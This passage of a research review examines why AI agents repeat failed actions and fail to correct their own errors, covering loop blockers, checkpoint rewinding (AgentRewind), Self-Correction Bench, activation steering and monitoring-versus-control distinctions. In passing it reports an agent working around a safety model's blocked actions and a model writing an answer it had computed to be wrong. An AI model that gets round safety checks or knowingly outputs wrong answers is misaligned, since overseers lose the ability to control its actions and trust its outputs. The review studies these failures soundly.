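The blocker stops repeated calls from taking effect but doesn't change the model's weights. The model still writes out every refused call in full, so the blocker saves no tokens. After a refusal, the warning is the agent's only new information, and the agent usually still prefers the same action. DeLoop makes the model less likely to propose the repeated call. With both in use, a repeated call got through in only 1.3% of tasks. The success rate was also slightly higher, but that result comes from a single run.

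Yu and colleagues had more success with Jev because their software replaced each repeated action with a new one. Jev picks its actions from a fixed list, so a replacement is easy to find. An agent that can write any shell command has no such list, so the harness would have to ask it for alternatives.

### Asking the agent to reflect

A harness can also respond to a loop by asking the model to think about what went wrong. Reflexion, a 2023 method, has an agent write a critique after a failed attempt and keep it in memory for the next one. Dupty and colleagues say the method's value depends on how well the model judges its own work, which small models do poorly. In results they quote for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Reflexion succeeded on 21.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 12.8% for prompting the model to reason before each action. Training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning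 method, reached 54.4%.

Chen and colleagues adapted Reflexion to work within a single run. Whenever a detector judged Qwen3-8B to be stuck, the model had to critique itself before its next action. They also tried a simple reminder and ending the run:

| Response when stuck | Loop rate | Success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Reminder | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
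| Self-critique | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| End the run | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |

None of these helped. Ending the run saved about two steps per task but lowered success by 3.4 points, which suggests that some of the agents flagged as stuck would have recovered. A stronger model might make better use of a critique, although Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 often kept looping in the Wikipedia games after noting that they had already visited a page.

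### Returning to an earlier state

An agent may know what it did wrong and still be unable to fix it. Its workspace may contain damaged files, and its context may be full of false assumptions and failed attempts. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent go back to a point before the mistake and continue from there.

Each time the model is about to make a decision, the software saves a checkpoint

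dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ),

where cₜ is the agent's context and sₜ is the state of the files in its workspace. The agent has two extra tools. One lists earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each. The other takes the agent back to the one it chooses, and requires it to write a note about what it has learned. The software restores the files and the context to the same moment and adds the note to the context. It reads the steps before that moment from its log, so it doesn't execute them again.

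In the `cart.py` example, suppose the agent discovers that its shell command broke the shipping rule. It could return to the checkpoint just before the command, with a note that `amount > 100` also appears in `shipping_fee`. Unlike restoring the last committed version, this would keep the user's uncommitted work.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on MettleBench, their set of 82 engineering assignments. Each has a hidden, ordered list of between 5 and 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program describes the first requirement that it fails, and the agent can try again. A run ends in failure after five consecutive submissions that fail at the same requirement. The researchers compared four strategies, with three runs of each:

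| Strategy | Success, GPT-5.4 | Success, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start over, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a safety model reviewing every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The safety model, which has only 4 billion parameters, nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate. It could block an action it classified as dangerous but couldn't undo one already taken, and the agent had to work around every false alarm.

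One of the assignments shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library that reads astronomical images, then build a catalog of image files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. With every strategy that Zhuang and colleagues describe for this task except starting over, the agent first ran the catalog program with a setting that overwrote the six files. When it had to continue from there, it created new malformed files that didn't match the originals, and it met 9 of the 10 requirements. Starting over restored the files but also erased the finished repairs to the library, and after 26 restarts the agent had met 8 requirements. With AgentRewind, it returned to the moment just before it built the catalog, kept the repairs, changed the setting and met all 10.

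Zhuang and colleagues also compared recovery from identical failures, so task difficulty can't explain the advantage. They took 50 failed runs and made two copies of each one's context and files. In both copies, they told the agent that it had failed repeatedly and asked for a different approach, but they let it rewind in only one. Agents recovered in 15 of the 50 copies with rewinding (30%) and 4 of the 50 without it (8%).

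### Why the files and the context must match

The researchers then removed one part of AgentRewind at a time, with GPT-5.4 on the same 82 tasks:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores both but carries no note back | 51.2% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewinding. If the software restores the context but not the files, the context no longer matches the workspace, and the agent may treat a file as intact when it has already overwritten it. Without a note, the agent returns to the same decision with no record of how it went and is likely to make the same choice again. Chen and colleagues similarly found that deleting the record of a call makes an agent far more likely to repeat it.

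Judging by the 65.9% figure, keeping the whole failed attempt in the context isn't ideal either. Letta also found that agents taking over a failed run did worst when they could see the full list of earlier actions. A short note may work better because it keeps the lesson without the text that misled the agent.

MettleBench probably makes rewinding look more useful than it would be in everyday work. Many of its tasks involve operations that are hard to reverse, although each task can be solved without going back. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks from other researchers, agents solved 83.1% of tasks with AgentRewind and 78.7% when they continued without rewinding, a difference of four tasks out of 89. The tests also set no limit on steps or tokens, so they don't show whether rewinding is worthwhile when these are limited.

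The agent also had help noticing its errors. After every rejected submission, the test program described what was wrong, and the harness asked the agent to choose whether to repair its work or rewind. This help mattered because an agent that thinks its broken shop is finished has no reason to use the rewind tool.

### What rewinding cannot undo

AgentRewind restores files in the workspace, except for Git's internal data and files containing secrets, so it may not bring back a commit history that the agent has rewritten. It also can't reverse network requests, calls to external services or changes in programs running outside the workspace. For example, it can't unsend an email or restore a record deleted from a remote database.

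Rewinding can even make such effects harder to handle. Suppose the agent opens a review request for its discount fix, then discovers the shipping error and returns to a checkpoint from before it opened the request. The request still exists on the code-hosting service, but the agent's restored context has no record of it, so the agent may open a second one unless it mentioned the first in its note. The harness therefore needs a separate log of external actions that rewinding doesn't erase, and the agent has to check it before acting outside the workspace again.

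## Missing training examples or missing self-monitoring

AgentRewind can take an agent back to the moment before a mistake, but the agent still has to notice the mistake and decide to go back. There are two common explanations for why agents often don't.

One possible explanation is that the model could repair its mistakes but has seen too few examples of this. Developers mostly teach models to answer by showing them finished solutions that contain no mistakes. A model that imitates these solutions learns very little about what to write after a wrong step.

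The second explanation is that the model can't reliably tell when its work is going wrong, or that its checks have little effect on what it does next. Training it on more examples of repairs might then teach it to sound as if it checks its work without making it better at telling good work from bad.

The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| | Missing examples | Missing self-monitoring |
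|---|---|---|
| A little training on corrections | Helps a lot, because the ability is already there | Makes the model revise more often, but not more accurately |
| Transfer to new tasks | Broad, if correcting oneself is a general habit | Weak, because the model has learned particular repairs |
| Errors the model sees but doesn't correct | Become rare once it has seen what to do next | Persist, if seeing an error has little effect on the next action |

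### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models fail to correct errors that they have the knowledge to correct. The test uses single answers without tools. For each question, Tsui places a wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In one example, the question is 1 + 1. When the user's message says the answer is 3, the model replies that it is 2. When the model's own reply starts with the same statement, the model ends the reply there without correcting it. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain this failure, since the model gave the right answer in the first case.

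The size of the gap is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's),

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the correct answer. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%.

Tsui tested 14 open models that don't write long reasoning. These are their average accuracies:

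| Test | Model's own error | User's error | Own error, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 grade-school math problems with an inserted mistake | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder math problems with a language model's real mistake | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averages 64.5%, but models vary widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B, with reasoning turned off, corrected 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot averaged 41.4%. It corrected 99.7% of the users' trivial errors and 42.7% of its own.

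Tsui wrote these errors into the replies, which keeps the error identical in both places and makes the comparison informative. But because the models didn't make the errors themselves, the 64.5% doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in everyday use, as Tsui points out.

### A shortage of corrections in the training data

To find out why models behave this way, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hold on" in the data that developers use to train models to answer. In ordinary collections such as OpenAssistant and OpenHermes2.5, the median example contains none of these words, and 95% of examples contain at most one. In OpenThoughts3, a collection of text by reasoning models, the median example contains 170. Some of that difference must come from length, because reasoning models write far more per problem, and "But" often appears where nothing needs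 correcting. Still, a model trained on the ordinary collections would rarely see a solution go wrong and then recover.

Training experiments give stronger evidence than word counts. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections. The training went through the traces only twice and adjusted a small set of added weights, yet it reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. The accuracies behind that figure are:

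| Test | Own error, before and after | User's error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 13.6% → 61.9% | 79.7% → 67.8% |
| Grade-school math | 1.9% → 36.3% | 65.2% → 55.6% |
| Harder math | 2.0% → 23.2% | 18.1% → 29.5% |

The gap narrowed mostly because the model became much more accurate at correcting its own errors on all three tests. On the first two, it also narrowed because the model got worse at correcting the user's errors.

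Over 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, while all three tests are mathematical or close to it. The missing-examples explanation predicts this broad transfer. However, switching between kinds of written reasoning is a small change compared with switching between tool environments. DeLoop's training made Qwen3-8B loop less in two entirely new environments, but the agent solved slightly fewer tasks there.

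Training on more data of this kind has a similar effect. DeepSeek trained two Llama models on 600,000 reasoning traces, and their blind spots were 84.1% smaller on average than those of the ordinary Llama models Tsui compared them with. These models learned by imitation, so a model can lose most of the blind spot without reinforcement learning of its own.

The blind spot can also shrink without any training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced it by 89.3% on average in Tsui's tests. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. So the models could already make many of these corrections once prompted to start. In the 1 + 1 example, part of the benefit may be that the model can no longer end its reply right after the wrong answer.

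### Examples that the model has already seen

The Qwen3 models are a problem for the simplest version of the missing-examples explanation. A user can turn their long reasoning on or off, and the weights are the same in both modes. These are the accuracies on the model's own errors, averaged over the three tests:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, with "Wait" | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
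| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Qwen3-14B has already been through the training that produces self-correcting reasoning, but with reasoning off it still leaves nearly nine in ten errors uncorrected, so the examples can't simply be missing from its training. Tsui suggests that the conversation's formatting puts the model into one of two distinct modes, and that what it learned in one doesn't fully carry over to the other.

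Similarly, a model may learn to correct itself when it reasons about a math problem but not when it writes a tool call. Qwen3-8B, from the same family, left most of its erroneous steps uncorrected in tool-use tasks before Li and Cai trained it. Those tasks are very different from Tsui's questions, but a high rate of correction in written reasoning doesn't guarantee a high rate in tool use.

Models trained specifically to use tools may also recover poorly from errors because they saw too few examples of repair. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models via Meta-Verification and Reflection Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers had trained such models only on correct trajectories. One of these models, ToolLLM, corrected 9.1% of its errors.

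### Knowing when to doubt an answer

Every item in Self-Correction Bench contains an error, so "Wait" is always the right thing to add. In ordinary use, wrong answers aren't labeled, so a harness would add the word to correct answers too. Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong, and adding "Wait" to every answer makes it fix half of the wrong ones, for a gain of 10 percentage points. If the word also makes the model abandon one in eight of its correct answers, the net gain is zero. GPT-3.5 lost accuracy by abandoning correct answers when Huang and colleagues had it review its own work.

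*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests of self-monitoring, uses the term "control without monitoring" for a blanket policy that doesn't distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. Adding "Wait" to every answer is such a policy. The 5,306 traces may have taught Llama when to recheck its answers, or only to recheck them more often. Either would raise the score on a test made entirely of errors, so the score doesn't show which happened.

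Prompting a model to reconsider seems to help less when the model has to work out for itself which rule it broke. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), eight frontier models wrote scientific test items that had to satisfy stated rules, critiqued their own work and tried again. On the first attempt, they often produced no valid items and averaged about one. Their second attempts were only modestly better and often broke the same rule. The paper attributes the gains mostly to chance, because a second attempt sometimes produces a valid item even if the model hasn't understood what was wrong with the first. Reasoning models had no advantage. All eight models are at least about a year old, so newer ones may do better.

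### Errors the models made themselves

Tsui also tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on errors they had made on their own and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in the user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the collection of problems.

Models recover from their own mistakes far less often than from planted ones. Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65.2% of the errors planted in grade-school problems when the errors came from the user, but from only 4.3% of its own mistakes in one collection of math problems. Difficulty explains part of the gap, because models make more of their natural mistakes on hard problems. In another collection, leaving out two sets of olympiad-level problems raised the share of their own mistakes that the models caught from 6–10% to 10–13%.

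Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The models may also have had the knowledge to catch some of the other errors but failed for another reason. The bound may be a little too high, though, because putting the error in the user's message also gives the model a new attempt, and some new attempts succeed by luck.

Removing the blind spot might therefore help models of this size only a little. If a model gets 30% of its answers wrong and could fix a tenth of those by treating them as someone else's, its accuracy would rise by three percentage points. Most of its errors would remain because it either can't solve the problem or can't find the mistake. Stronger models might catch many more of their own errors this way, but Tsui didn't include them in the test of natural errors.

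### How the model represents whose turn it is

Tsui then looked inside two of the models for the cause of the difference between their own errors and the user's. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error and calculated

d = average of (activations when the error is the model's own − activations when it is the user's).

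The direction d is the average difference between two sets of activations. Tsui calls it the conversational-role direction. Directions calculated from different sets of questions resembled each other much more than expected by chance, so d doesn't just reflect the content of particular problems.

To test whether this direction affects behavior, Tsui subtracted a multiple of d from the activations while the model processed its own error, which made them more like the activations for a user's error. On the grade-school problems, subtracting three times d raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on its own errors from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random vector of the same size left accuracy at 1.9%, and adding d instead reduced it to zero.

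The role of the text therefore causally affects whether the model corrects it. But the same model reaches 65.2% when the error really is in the user's message, so the direction accounts for only part of the difference. On the trivial questions, Llama's accuracy rose to 48.6% but then fell to 27.3% with a stronger push. Qwen2.5-7B improved less at the same strength and showed no clear improvement on the trivial questions, perhaps because its blind spot there was already small.

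"Wait" seems to work differently. It moved the activations along d less than a tenth as far as subtracting d once would, yet it greatly improved correction. Tsui suggests that models learn from ordinary text that people usually reconsider after a word like this.

These experiments don't show that the model has an internal signal for errors. The direction d depends on whose turn the text is in, and that applies to correct answers as well as errors. Authorship may not be what matters, either. When the error is in the user's message, the model also starts a new reply, so Tsui's design can't separate the effect of the new turn from the effect of who seems to have written the text.

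A harness could use this result without changing the model's activations, by passing an agent's work to a second agent as if it came from a user. Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems may partly avoid the blind spot this way. They don't do so reliably, since agents in the failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined often ignored evidence from other agents.

### A mathematical explanation that does not hold up

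Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, claim to derive the blind spot from how errors spread through a model's calculations. They describe how a small disturbance at one step changes the next step with a matrix Jₜ, and multiply these matrices together:

F = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_T.

The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of F. If the same matrix F acts on a disturbance again and again, the disturbance eventually dies out when ρ is below 1 and can grow when ρ is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ ≥ 1, because its own error then persists and carries the later text along with it. They also claim that a correction word works if its relative effect on the activations, κ, satisfies

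κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

The second formula fails for the models it is supposed to explain. Petrova and Vejsiu estimate ρ at 1.31 for Llama-3-8B, which puts the threshold at −0.31/2.31 ≈ −0.13. Since κ can't be negative, it is above the threshold for every word. They acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous when ρ ≥ 1 and say that training has to reduce ρ first, but "Wait" worked in Tsui's tests without any training. To reproduce that result, they use ρ = 0.95, a value at which their theory predicts no blind spot. In their proof, they also derive that κ must be below the threshold, then conclude that it must be above it.

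The theory also has trouble explaining the basic comparison. It treats a user's error as fixed text and a model's own error as a disturbance in the calculation, but in Self-Correction Bench both errors are fixed text that Tsui inserted, so this difference can't explain the gap.

Petrova and Vejsiu also report experiments in which models with ρ above 1 have large blind spots and models with ρ below 1 have small ones. But developers also trained the two groups differently, so any other property that reasoning training changes would separate them just as well as ρ does. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The blind spots of the four text models average about 36%, but the main comparison gives their starting rate as 64.5%, the same figure as Tsui's average for 14 models. The paper gives no good reason to prefer either explanation of why agents fail to correct themselves.

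### Agents and their own tool calls

*Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for tool use. Its benchmark, ReflecTool-Bench, has 968 conversations involving 88 tools in ten domains, with deliberately inserted user or assistant errors. In one task, the model diagnoses errors in somebody else's conversation, and in the other, it has to detect and repair its own earlier tool-use mistakes.

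The 12 models found the users' errors reliably but struggled to find the assistant's, and they did much worse with their own conversations than with somebody else's. So the blind spot doesn't seem limited to math problems.

The cause is less clear here than in Tsui's test, because users and assistants make different kinds of mistakes. A user might give the wrong date for a flight, while an assistant might put the right date in the wrong field, an error that could be harder to spot whoever makes it. The task about the model's own mistakes also requires a repair, which the other task doesn't. The benchmark shows that models handle their own tool errors badly, but not how much of the difference between the tasks comes from the errors being their own.

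### Monitoring without control

The self-monitoring explanation covers two possible problems. An agent may not notice that something is wrong, or it may notice and not change course. In 1990, the psychologists Nelson and Narens made a similar distinction in people between monitoring, which provides information about how a task is going, and control, which uses that information to change behavior. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also lists noticing an error and adjusting one's actions to correct it as separate abilities.

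*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes "monitoring-without-control", in which a model has signals about its own reliability but doesn't use them to choose its actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a model may represent information about the quality of its answer without reliably acting on it. It adds that the evidence for monitoring and the evidence for control aren't equally strong.

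One way to look for such a signal is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is correct. If the probe works on new questions, the activations contain information related to correctness. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may only have learned to recognize hard questions, which models get wrong more often. To show that a model uses the signal, researchers would have to change it and see whether the model behaves differently, as Tsui did with the conversational-role direction. With an agent, they could push the activations toward the state typical of a wrong step and see whether the agent starts checking its work.

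Other tests look only at behavior. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* adapts a psychology experiment in which people answer questions and then decide whether to submit or withhold each answer. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and withholds 30 answers. About 70% of its submitted answers will be correct if it withholds at random, and all of them will be correct if it withholds exactly the 30 wrong ones. Unlike Self-Correction Bench, this test lowers the score of a model that doubts everything, because doubting everything doesn't make the submitted answers more accurate.

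The records of agents' runs contain both monitoring failures, in which an agent overlooks evidence of its error, and control failures, in which it acknowledges the evidence but carries on. Monitoring failures were more common in the failed multi-agent runs. When Qwen3-8B repeated calls that were still in its context, it could have been a failure of either kind.

Some failures that look like poor control may come from poor diagnosis. In *BenchTrace* (2026), agents reflected on a failure and were then tested on whether they could avoid it. The benchmark scored whether they detected the failure, found the step where it happened and explained its cause. Nearly all the agents detected the failure, so detection didn't predict which of them would avoid it later. Finding the right step was associated with worse results overall, which the researchers attribute to agents that found the step but misunderstood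 the cause. Agents that got all three right avoided the failure significantly more often.

Similarly, in the `cart.py` task, an agent that knows which edit failed still can't tell what to change unless it knows about the tabs.

### Computing one answer and writing another

A behavior called answer thrashing, which became known through Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Opus 4.6, is harder to explain as a wrong diagnosis. According to *When the Seam Shows* (Parker, 2026), researchers observed it during training, when the model computed the correct answer to a math problem but could not write it. *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter* (Papirus) reports that the model had received a wrong answer to this problem in training. The model repeatedly computed 24 but wrote 48, and said in its output that a demon had possessed it.

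If these accounts are accurate, the model calculated the correct answer and wrote that something was going wrong, but still gave the wrong answer. This is a clear case of monitoring without control. The failure also resulted from training, where the model learned the wrong answer. The problem was a bad example rather than a missing one, and it influenced the output more than the model's own calculation did.

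Papirus also reports that Anthropic found internal features associated with panic, frustration and anxiety active during these episodes. These features suggest that the model's internal state changed when the two answers conflicted, but they don't show that it represented 24 as correct and 48 as wrong. *Claude Opus 4.6 is driven* quotes Claude describing a memorized wrong answer overriding the correct one. Claude was responding to the system card, so its comment isn't independent evidence of what happened inside the model.

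These accounts also don't show how common the behavior is, or whether it happens when an agent uses tools. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which came after the one for Opus 4.6, also has a section on answer thrashing.

### Whether the two explanations exclude each other

Missing training examples could be the reason a model fails to monitor itself, so both explanations can be true of the same model. If training never required a model to check its own work, it may not have learned to do so, and the right training might teach it.

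The practical disagreement is over what kind of training would help. For planted errors, the evidence favors the missing-examples explanation, since models already have the knowledge to correct many of them, and either a few thousand examples or a single word gets them to use it. But small models miss most of the errors they make themselves, even when those errors appear in the user's message, so getting them to treat their own errors as someone else's would still leave most of them uncorrected.

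A better experiment would use both correct and incorrect steps from an agent's own runs. Researchers could train the agent on repairs in one environment, then test it in another and measure how many errors it flags, how many correct steps it flags by mistake, and how many of the flagged errors it repairs. If the training only makes the agent doubt its steps more, it will flag more errors and more correct steps. If the training improves monitoring, the agent will flag more errors without flagging more correct steps. If the main problem is control or diagnosis, the agent will flag its errors but not repair them.

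In the `cart.py` task, an agent that had only learned to doubt itself would reopen the file after every edit and might undo some good edits, while one that had learned to monitor its work would be much more likely to reopen the file after the shell command that broke the shipping rule.
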